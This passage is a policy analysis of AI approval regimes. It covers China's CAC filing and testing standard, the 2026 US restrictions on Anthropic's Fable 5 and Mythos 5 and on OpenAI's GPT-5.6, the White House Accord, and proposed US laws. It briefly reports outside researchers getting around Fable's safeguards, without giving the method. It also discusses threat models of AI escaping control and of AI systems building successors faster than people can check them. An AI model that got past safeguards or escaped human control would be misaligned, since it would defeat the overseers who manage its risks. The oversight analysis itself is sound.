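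Many local governments reward companies for getting national clearance. The compliance guide lists payments of 1 million yuan in the city of Jiaxing and in a Beijing development zone, and up to 500,000 yuan in Hangzhou. Provincial officials therefore do the first review in places that compete to have more cleared models. The second review, in Beijing, usefully checks any temptation to be lenient.

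### The test questions and pass marks

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, supports the filing process. It took effect in November 2025 and recommends three tests of a model's answers, each with a minimum number of questions.

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
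|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers acceptable? | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Does the model refuse when it should? | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Does it answer when it should? | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

An acceptable answer contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The question bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the others.

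The third test makes political control more demanding because a model can't pass by refusing to discuss politics. Some of the questions it should answer are about China's political system, history and national heroes, and it has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way.

The standard also requires a company to reject any source of training data if more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy". People must check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images.

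The company builds its own question bank, and the standard suggests using such a bank to improve the model as well as to test it. A high score may therefore show only that the model has learned the questions. Officials also run their own tests, which reduces this problem, but they don't publish their questions. Stu Woo of The Wall Street Journal reports that specialised agencies now help companies pass.

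Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted the standard, along with a police research institute. Developers know a lot about what such tests can measure, which is a good reason to involve them. But involving them also gave large companies a say in the test that they and their smaller competitors have to pass.

### What the regime leaves out

The 31 risks do not specifically include chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI. If the chemistry model explained how to make a nerve agent, a tester might count the answer as promoting terrorism or endangering someone's health, but the standard does not require any question on the subject. The 90% pass mark is also far too low for this kind of danger, since a model could pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000.

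Recent rules have extended the system to new products without adding these dangers to the test. The CAC now clears AI that runs on phones. It has also cleared the first service under the rules on humanlike AI that took effect in July 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). A government-backed framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is guidance and sets no standard that a filing must meet.

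The regime does not apply a public interest test. The Interim Measures list the public interest among their aims, and under the standard, companies are expected to show that AI is necessary and suitable in each field they serve. But the published procedure does not require officials to weigh a service's benefits against its risks.

Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese company could therefore train the chemistry model and let its own chemists use it without clearance. A service sold only to businesses may also be exempt, although Bit Wise heard that officials sometimes apply the Measures to such products. The Measures don't mention the publication of model weights. The compliance guide warns, however, that a beta test open to anyone counts as a public service.

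### How many services the CAC clears

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had cleared 190 models by August 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 748 by the end of 2025, including 446 cleared that year. The table continues the count with official figures from the CAC, Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The May and June figures are differences between published totals.

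| 2026 | Full filings | Lighter registrations |
|---|---|---|
| January–February | 48 | 46 |
| March–April | 72 | 49 |
| May–June | 120 | 68 |
| July–August | 124 | 133 |
| September–October | 133 | 224 |
| Total since the lists began | 1,245 | 955 |

In September and October, the CAC cleared about 67 services a month, more than the number of wholly new drugs the FDA approves in a year. This comparison makes the CAC look more efficient than it is, because a drug application contains results from years of trials and many of the Chinese decisions are probably easy. The cleared services include a customer service bot from Tesla and a virtual assistant from Mercedes-Benz.

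The lighter registration process reduces the number of full reviews. A company whose product uses a cleared model without changing it only has to register with the local CAC office and doesn't have to submit a safety assessment report. If the company fine-tunes the model, it needs a full filing. This is a sensible way to avoid testing the same model hundreds of times, but it works less well when the danger comes from the product built around the model, such as an assistant that can also make payments or control machinery.

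The official lists don't include waiting times, so it is much harder to tell how long companies wait. The compliance guide suggests allowing about five months before filing, but that includes preparing data and training the model, so it doesn't measure the regulator's speed. In 2024, a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering limiting full reviews to riskier models. The later increase in clearances could reflect better organisation, lighter scrutiny or simpler applications.

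The lists show only one service that changed its filing details in September and October 2026, although AI companies revise their models often. Some updates may appear as new filings, but many probably reach users without another national review. The standard leaves it to companies to reassess a model after an important update.

### Keeping pace and controlling speech

These figures support the view that approval can keep pace with a fast-moving industry. The CAC has greatly increased its output, and a standard test with fixed pass marks probably helped. But the regulator is fast partly because it asks fairly narrow questions. It doesn't have to estimate the chance of a disaster or decide how many new medicines would justify that risk.

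Loesel (2026), an analyst at the James Madison Institute in the United States, draws a more pessimistic lesson in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*. Loesel argues that China's light registration duty grew into a licensing system that lets the state decide what AI products may say. An American approval process could develop in the same way, Loesel argues, with officials first asking for protection against cyberweapons and later asking why a model disagrees with federal policy.

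Loesel is right that the filing duty became much stronger than the text of the rules suggested, but the system controlled speech from the start. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values", and the government already censored search engines and social media. China is therefore weak evidence that an approval process built for safety will come to be used for censorship. The disputes over American broadcast licences are better evidence, because US officials used an approval power to influence speech despite strong constitutional protection.

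The Chinese case shows that requiring approval can be an effective way for a government to control speech. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) reports that chatbots refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or question Xi Jinping's legitimacy, and must end the conversation if a user asks too many such questions in a row. Approval makes companies build censorship into their products before release, whereas ordinary censors have to find and delete posts after people write them.

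### Whether clearance has slowed Chinese developers

In 2024, the approval process was commonly seen as a burden on AI companies. Axios cites a Wall Street Journal report that companies had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would refuse to answer. Cleaning political content out of training data also took time and computing power. The current standard sets a minimum of 3,000 questions in total. Either the burden has fallen since 2024 or officials expect much more than the minimum.

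Chinese AI still advanced quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls 2022 to early 2025 a "Catch-Up Era", in which the government loosened its restrictions to help the economy, and says that DeepSeek's breakthrough ended that period. Because model clearance arrived while other policies were becoming friendlier to the industry, its separate effect is hard to measure. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reports that the industry's main concern has been access to advanced chips, with regulation as a further constraint.

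Requiring approval before public launch, rather than before training, also limits the harm to developers. A company can keep training a model and using it internally during the review, so a slow review delays the launch in China more than it delays research. The company can also launch abroad first. The reviews have delayed Chinese companies and cost them money, but have not stopped them from building strong models. A rule requiring approval before training, which China has not tried, could slow them much more.

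## US control of frontier model releases in 2026

No US law requires a company to get permission before it releases an AI model. Yet in the summer of 2026 the federal government kept the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI off the open market while officials examined them. It used export controls in one case and a request in the other, whereas China's regulator had withheld its acceptance of a filing.

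### The order of 2 June

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to selected partners. The announcement started months of argument in Washington over how strictly the government should oversee such models. Some officials publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. A draft order would have asked developers to submit models for review up to 90 days before public release. Industry representatives objected that this would delay their products, and the final version shortened the period to 30 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

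President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can voluntarily ask whether a model qualifies, then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help the government choose those partners.

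The order's trigger covers only cyber capabilities, so a chemistry model that could design a nerve agent but was bad at hacking would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that narrow criteria, a short review or a developer's refusal to take part could each leave gaps.

The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models shall "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing" requirement. This means that agencies cannot use the section as authority for a licence. It does not ban licensing altogether, although people often read it that way, and another clause preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

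### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company would need a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and could face civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

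According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic tested the finding and concluded that several weaker models, including competitors', could produce the same results. It still trained an extra filter, which it says stops the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, found both extraordinarily strong.

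The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, but not Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could use the model, because they had approved the Mythos users by name. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

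The controls also affected internal deployment, which rules on public release usually do not cover. Until 26 June, Anthropic's foreign employees needed a licence to use Mythos 5, whatever their work, while its American employees could use the model for anything the company allowed.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing its next model, GPT-5.6, with officials since before the Anthropic shutdown. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked it to limit the launch to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source said they asked because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and wanted to be sure every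 relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

OpenAI agreed, and the limited preview began on 26 June. Accounts differ on how much control the government had over who took part. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the government had to clear customers first. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government who was taking part. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

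CAISI then ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On the night of 7 July, OpenAI announced that the model would launch publicly on 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had approved the launch. The approval came about 12 days after the preview began, and the model launched a day or so later.

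The public waited only briefly for the two models, but those waits don't include the developers' earlier work with the government. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with the US government for weeks before launch, and OpenAI's talks had begun well before its preview. Both cases also had the attention of a cabinet secretary. The government might be much slower if several developers had models waiting at once, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the June order is unclear about what resources the agencies will have for testing.

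### Standard, reasons and appeal

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government acted | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Reported concern | A weakness in safeguards, and use by foreign military intelligence | "Mythos-like" capability |
| Who acted | The Commerce Secretary | Two White House offices, with the Commerce Secretary involved |
| Legal force | Licence requirement, with penalties | Request |
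| Time until general access | 19 days from the shutdown | 13 days from the start of the preview |

The government did not publish a standard that the model had to meet in either case. The letter to Anthropic cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department put temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it tell a company that particular exports need a licence, in this case because a foreign military's intelligence service might use the product. Neither power specifies how capable a model must be, or how weak its safeguards must be, before the department should act.

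The Commerce Department has often sent letters of this kind to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security explains. Unlike an exported chip, an AI model can stay on a server in the United States and send text to users abroad. It is unsettled whether such a reply is an export, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. If it isn't, the department had much less power over Anthropic than it assumed. The case did not settle the question, because Anthropic complied and the department withdrew the controls 18 days later.

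It is also unclear how many officials took part in the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the action and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Less than two weeks after sending the letter, Lutnick wanted the whole government to agree on OpenAI's model. The officials may have learned from the first case, or the later request may have left more time for consultation.

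The government gave few reasons. Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, but did not explain why these two models posed that risk when others did not. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, said the company had received only verbal evidence of the problem with Fable. Six days later, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, told Lutnick that his action appeared to be a significant new use of export controls and raised important questions for the rest of the industry.

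Anthropic had little chance of a useful appeal. The June order gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Even if Anthropic had found grounds to sue, it would have lost business every day while it waited for a ruling. Instead, its engineers met Commerce Department officials the following Monday and tried to persuade them.

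Nobody had to apply a public interest test either. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Export officials use "diversion" to mean a product reaching the wrong users. A model's benefits seem to have mattered mainly in deciding who could get early access, since the June order says trusted partners should help protect critical infrastructure.

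### The security case for acting

The government had a better case for intervening than it made in its few public statements. Fable and Mythos used the same underlying model, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards kept the public from using those abilities through Fable, and Anthropic thought someone would probably find a general way around them eventually.

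When officials heard about a partial weakness, they could not immediately know whether there was also a more serious one. A few days without Fable would do much less harm than a foreign attack on hospitals or banks. The shutdown was also effective, because Anthropic had not published the weights and customers used the models on servers that the company or its partners controlled.

OpenAI reasoned similarly about its own model. The strongest version of GPT-5.6 did not reach the company's threshold for the most dangerous cyber capabilities. But OpenAI said one reason for a phased release was that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model.

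This is a good argument for a brief emergency stop, but a weaker one for keeping Fable off the market for 19 days. Anthropic said the reported flaw gave users nothing they couldn't already get from less capable models. Officials may have had other evidence, but they haven't published it, so outsiders have mostly heard the company's side. Anthropic also warned that withdrawing models over such narrow flaws would halt nearly all new releases. It had an interest in saying so, but the warning is plausible because no developer has found a way to prevent every bypass.

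Export controls were also poorly suited to the danger. Under the letter, Anthropic would have needed a licence to give access to a Canadian engineer protecting a hospital, but not to an American criminal. The order protected the public from American criminals only because Anthropic could not tell which users it covered and had to shut everyone out.

### The dispute over de facto licensing

The White House denies that it approves models. After the reports about GPT-5.6, an official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. This is true of OpenAI in a narrow legal sense, because nothing published shows that the government ordered it to wait. But it does not describe what happened to Anthropic, which had received a written demand to apply for a licence. OpenAI knew about that demand when it agreed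 to the government's request.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the export controls implicitly threatened every other developer, and that the president had in effect created a licensing system without Congress. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It mainly objects that the government acted in secret and has a record of punishing its critics. Since February, the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic over an attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". The think tank also raises the possibility that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but nothing in the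 published rules would reveal it.

The evidence of retaliation is mixed. The earlier fight gave officials a possible motive, and the lack of detailed reasons makes retaliation hard to rule out. But Amazon's researchers gave the warning about Fable, and the government restricted OpenAI's model soon afterwards. All of Anthropic's published concessions concern security. The government also let Anthropic's models return within three weeks. If it had wanted to punish the company, it could probably have kept them off the market for longer, although even a short shutdown is an effective warning.

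The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite political direction. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, calls drug-style approval "deeply flawed" but thinks the informal system may be worse, because a regime set up by Congress would at least have to decide on technical grounds, give public reasons and allow appeals.

Londoño is right about procedure. Unlike a drug company dealing with the FDA, Anthropic got neither a standard beforehand nor a detailed explanation afterwards. The informal system is therefore less predictable for developers, but its speed is a large advantage, since the two AI companies waited less than three weeks, far less than a drug company does.

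Londoño also expects the government to retaliate against companies that refuse its supposedly voluntary tests. The Anthropic case is weak evidence for this, because the company had let the government test Fable's safeguards before launch. It suggests instead that cooperation does not protect a company from a sudden reversal. Developers have less reason to volunteer for tests if passing them does not prevent this.

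The companies do not object to government control in principle. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by law, and OpenAI wants a process that officials can repeat for later models. Both think tanks want Congress to write the rules, and several pending bills would replace the current arrangement.

Case-by-case approval also risks regulatory capture. On 30 June, the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models, dedicated staff, evaluation tools and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. Some of this continued earlier work, and the support could make the tests much better. But a company that needs an official's permission has a strong reason to be generous, as Skydance had when it made promises to the FCC. An agency that tests models on a developer's computers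 with the developer's tools may also find it harder to challenge that developer.

On 5 June, Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA helps decide which models need early review, and its own staff stand to benefit from early access. That access could make the agency a better judge of what the models can do, but it could also tempt officials to keep a useful model from everyone else for longer than necessary.

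### What two cases can show about consistency

Both cases involved models with exceptional hacking abilities, and both companies served a selected group before the general public gained or regained access. A source told Axios that this was "what's happening with models of that caliber", which suggests that officials had at least a rough idea of which models needed attention.

Outsiders have not seen the standard officials used, so they cannot tell whether officials treated like cases alike. If officials objected to what Fable did when users got around its safeguards, the decision was inconsistent, because other models could do the same things and stayed on the market. If they were worried that a better bypass might expose the much greater abilities Fable shared with Mythos, it was reasonable to stop Fable and leave the weaker models alone.

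The government ordered Anthropic to act but only made a request of OpenAI, and the reason for this harsher treatment is also unclear. It may have been Anthropic's bad relations with the administration. Or it may have been timing, since Fable was already in public use, while officials could still ask OpenAI to wait. The models, their safeguards and the warnings about them differed too, and two cases are too few to tell which difference mattered.

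The US government could measure its consistency, as researchers have done with ethics boards, by having two teams assess the same model separately and then compare their findings. It could also publish its test results after a delay, along with the cases in which it decided not to intervene. The public would learn more about the government's standard from a comparable model it left alone than from another temporary restriction.

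### The unpublished framework and the White House Accord

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review framework. They reportedly finished in early August, according to the Center for American Progress, but the administration did not publish the result. On 9 September, a group of advocates asked Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to its text, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable before its launch. Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources are not independent.

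If the government published its tests of hacking ability, developers could train models to pass them and criminals might learn from the questions. This justifies keeping the test questions secret, as Chinese officials do with theirs, but not the deadlines, the names of the responsible agencies or a company's right to challenge a decision.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump,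 AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The Accord originally had no deadlines. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government's AI task force adopted its charter in October. On 3 December the task force met the companies and announced deadlines, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal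 standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

These commitments could reveal problems that a short government test before release would miss, especially in how companies use models internally. But the Accord is not an approval regime, because no company has to wait for an auditor's verdict before training or releasing a model. The companies will also choose their own auditors, who may be reluctant to upset a client, a concern critics also raise about commercial ethics boards. The announced dates are only for hiring the auditors, and the companies have not agreed to any deadline for finishing the audits.

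## Proposed laws for approving AI development

Congress has not yet required anyone to get approval for a frontier model, but researchers, campaigners, AI companies and legislators have all drafted rules that would. Under nearly all of these drafts, approval depends only on whether a model is safe enough. One House bill also requires a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, but it does not explicitly authorize anyone to reject a model that fails that test.

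### Early designs, 2017 to 2024

In 2017 the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an "FDA for algorithms". A federal agency would sort algorithms by complexity and danger, and developers of the most dangerous ones would have to prove them safe and effective before selling them. As in drug law, requiring proof of effectiveness would make the agency consider some of the benefits as well as the risks. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues suggested licences for releasing general-purpose models, and perhaps for training them.

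The law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale went furthest in placing the burden of proof on developers. In a 2024 article, they argued that a developer should have to justify high-risk AI before anyone uses it, by showing that the system is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate and open to correction. The appropriateness requirement would let a regulator consider whether a system should exist at all. But the developer would have to meet every requirement, so a large benefit could not make up for failing one.

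*Certified Safe* would require approval before training and again before deployment, based only on safety. According to Mowshowitz in *RTFB*, a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration with risk classes and emergency powers.

### Permission before training

Belfield proposes that regulators eventually approve each frontier training run in advance. The company would describe the capabilities it expects, its security and its plans for testing. The run should not go ahead unless the regulator could be assured that the risks were low. Belfield, writing in 2024, expected five to ten companies to matter, each training a frontier model once or twice a year, which implies at most about 20 decisions a year. That estimate may now be too low. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 only two months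 apart, although several releases can come from one training run.

The regime would rely on control of advanced chips, so that a company that refused oversight could not accumulate enough of them for a frontier training run. To find hidden runs, auditors could send cryptographic puzzles to random chips in a data centre. A late response might mean that the chip was busy with unreported training. The test would not reveal the content of the work to the auditors.

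*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes three licences. Developers would need one to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, data centres would need another if their capacity exceeds 10^17 operations per second, and companies that build applications on a licensed model would need a third. The regulator would automatically approve applications that add no significant capability. A data centre just above the threshold would take about three years to perform 10^25 operations, so the second licence would cover many sites that could never train a frontier model on their own. The low threshold makes it harder to split a training run between unlicensed sites, but it also adds a lot of licences.

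ControlAI would also ban some capabilities outright, including superintelligence and AI systems that improve other AI systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says AI companies have used models for years to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips. Read literally, the ban would cover much of that work. The plan sets no deadline for licensing decisions and gives no right of appeal.

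### What OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would make a stronger CAISI the government's main evaluator of frontier models and of AI's ability to improve itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an annotated copy of the blueprint, objects that it presents CAISI's duties as a list, although some cannot work until others are in place. Evaluation becomes approval only if somebody can act on a bad result. In the summer of 2026, CAISI ran tests, but the Commerce Secretary held the power to withdraw Fable.

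Anthropic asked for a government veto in the same month. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which need official certification before they carry passengers. A qualified third party would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could "block or deter" the release of a model with unacceptable risks. For downstream products such as medicines, Amodei worried more about slow regulators than about missed risks. Under this approach, the chemistry model would face a new barrier to release, but the drugs it helped discover might reach patients faster.

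The proposal summarized in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Fines would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations. The words "or deter" leave open whether the law would block the release of a dangerous model or only fine the company, which could then release the model anyway and pay the fine.

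In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a law that would let the government block training and internal deployment as well as release. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, supports the power but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them. Lifland still prefers a government veto to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

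Amodei's most novel idea is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve later frontier models. The wait is meant to stop AI systems from building their successors faster than people can check them. An agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic is already running a 14-day version, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater"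 capabilities, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

A waiting period ends whether or not anyone has examined the model, so it is not an approval regime. It could become one if the agency kept extending the wait until it was satisfied. Companies would then need the agency's permission in practice, much as Chinese companies came to need the CAC's acceptance of a filing.

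### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill places more duties on larger developers. Anyone who releases a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it. Large developers must also register and publish a safety framework. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization".

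The verifier gets access to the developer's staff, systems and records, and reports at least every six months on risks from both internal use and release. The developer then has 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has seven more days to say whether the fixes are adequate. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report.

The verifier judges whether a model's safeguards are strong enough that its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This public interest test is almost the same as the expected-value rule for the chemistry model. Using the earlier figures, a $20 billion benefit would justify a 0.2% chance of a $10 trillion disaster. If the developer persuaded its verifier that the benefit was $100 billion, the acceptable risk would rise to about 1%. The developer therefore gains from generous estimates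 of benefit, and the bill provides no scale for checking them.

The test also favours approval because it counts every benefit but only catastrophic harms. A rise in ordinary fraud would not count against a model, however large the total, unless individual incidents were large enough to count as catastrophic. The verifier also does not have to ask whether a safer model could deliver the same benefits, a kind of check that REACH requires for some chemicals. The Commerce Department can set minimum requirements, but each verifier proposes its own methods, so two verifiers could disagree about the same model.

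Developers choose their own verifiers, which could make verifiers more lenient. The bill's best protection against this is that a verifier must lose its licence if models it has checked turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. But the bill also shields licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a disaster. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, defends private verifiers by arguing that the necessary tests do not exist yet. The lack of tests is a reason to let several organisations try to develop them, but it also means that officials will struggle to judge whether an applicant's methods are adequate, which they must do before granting a licence.

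Developers don't have to wait for a favourable report before releasing a model. The Commerce Secretary has the power to stop a model, but applies a different test. An emergency order requires an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this includes a present risk of a disaster that is not close, though a company would surely contest that reading.

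The Secretary can start with a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. The company then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The government must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it. The company can challenge a final order in federal court, which may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

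Under these rules, the Commerce Department would have had to give Anthropic a written basis for its order in the Fable case, including its reason for acting without notice, and reveal its evidence at any hearing. But the rules might not have shortened the shutdown, because the order could have lasted 45 days before a court could review its merits, more than twice as long as the actual shutdown. The Secretary would also have decided the appeal against the Secretary's own order.

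The FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to prevent improvised controls. However, Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could argue that this is a separate reason to which the Act's limit doesn't apply.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that developers must report stolen weights or the loss of control of a model even if nobody is harmed, but officials can stop a model only over a much larger danger. The bill also overrides state laws on frontier AI disclosure, audits and incident reports. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called an earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because it overrode so much state law.

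### Anthropic's leaked bill and its rivals in Congress

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The bill sets the same minimum harm as the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators would register with the department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours.

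Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the bill would let evaluators certify themselves and bar the department from ever setting standards for them. The court would decide every question "without deference" to officials or evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the bill does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge could still do so, but the text favours release. Hashim considers the bill's provisions on company security and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

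Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection from abuse, and compared the procedure to emergency action on workplace safety (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Mowshowitz answers that in a workplace emergency a court can issue a temporary order before the company is told, which is an argument for stopping the model first and hearing the dispute afterwards. Cimino also said the bill would not replace export controls, while Stanciuc reports that it bars any other agency from suspending a model. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part on state law.

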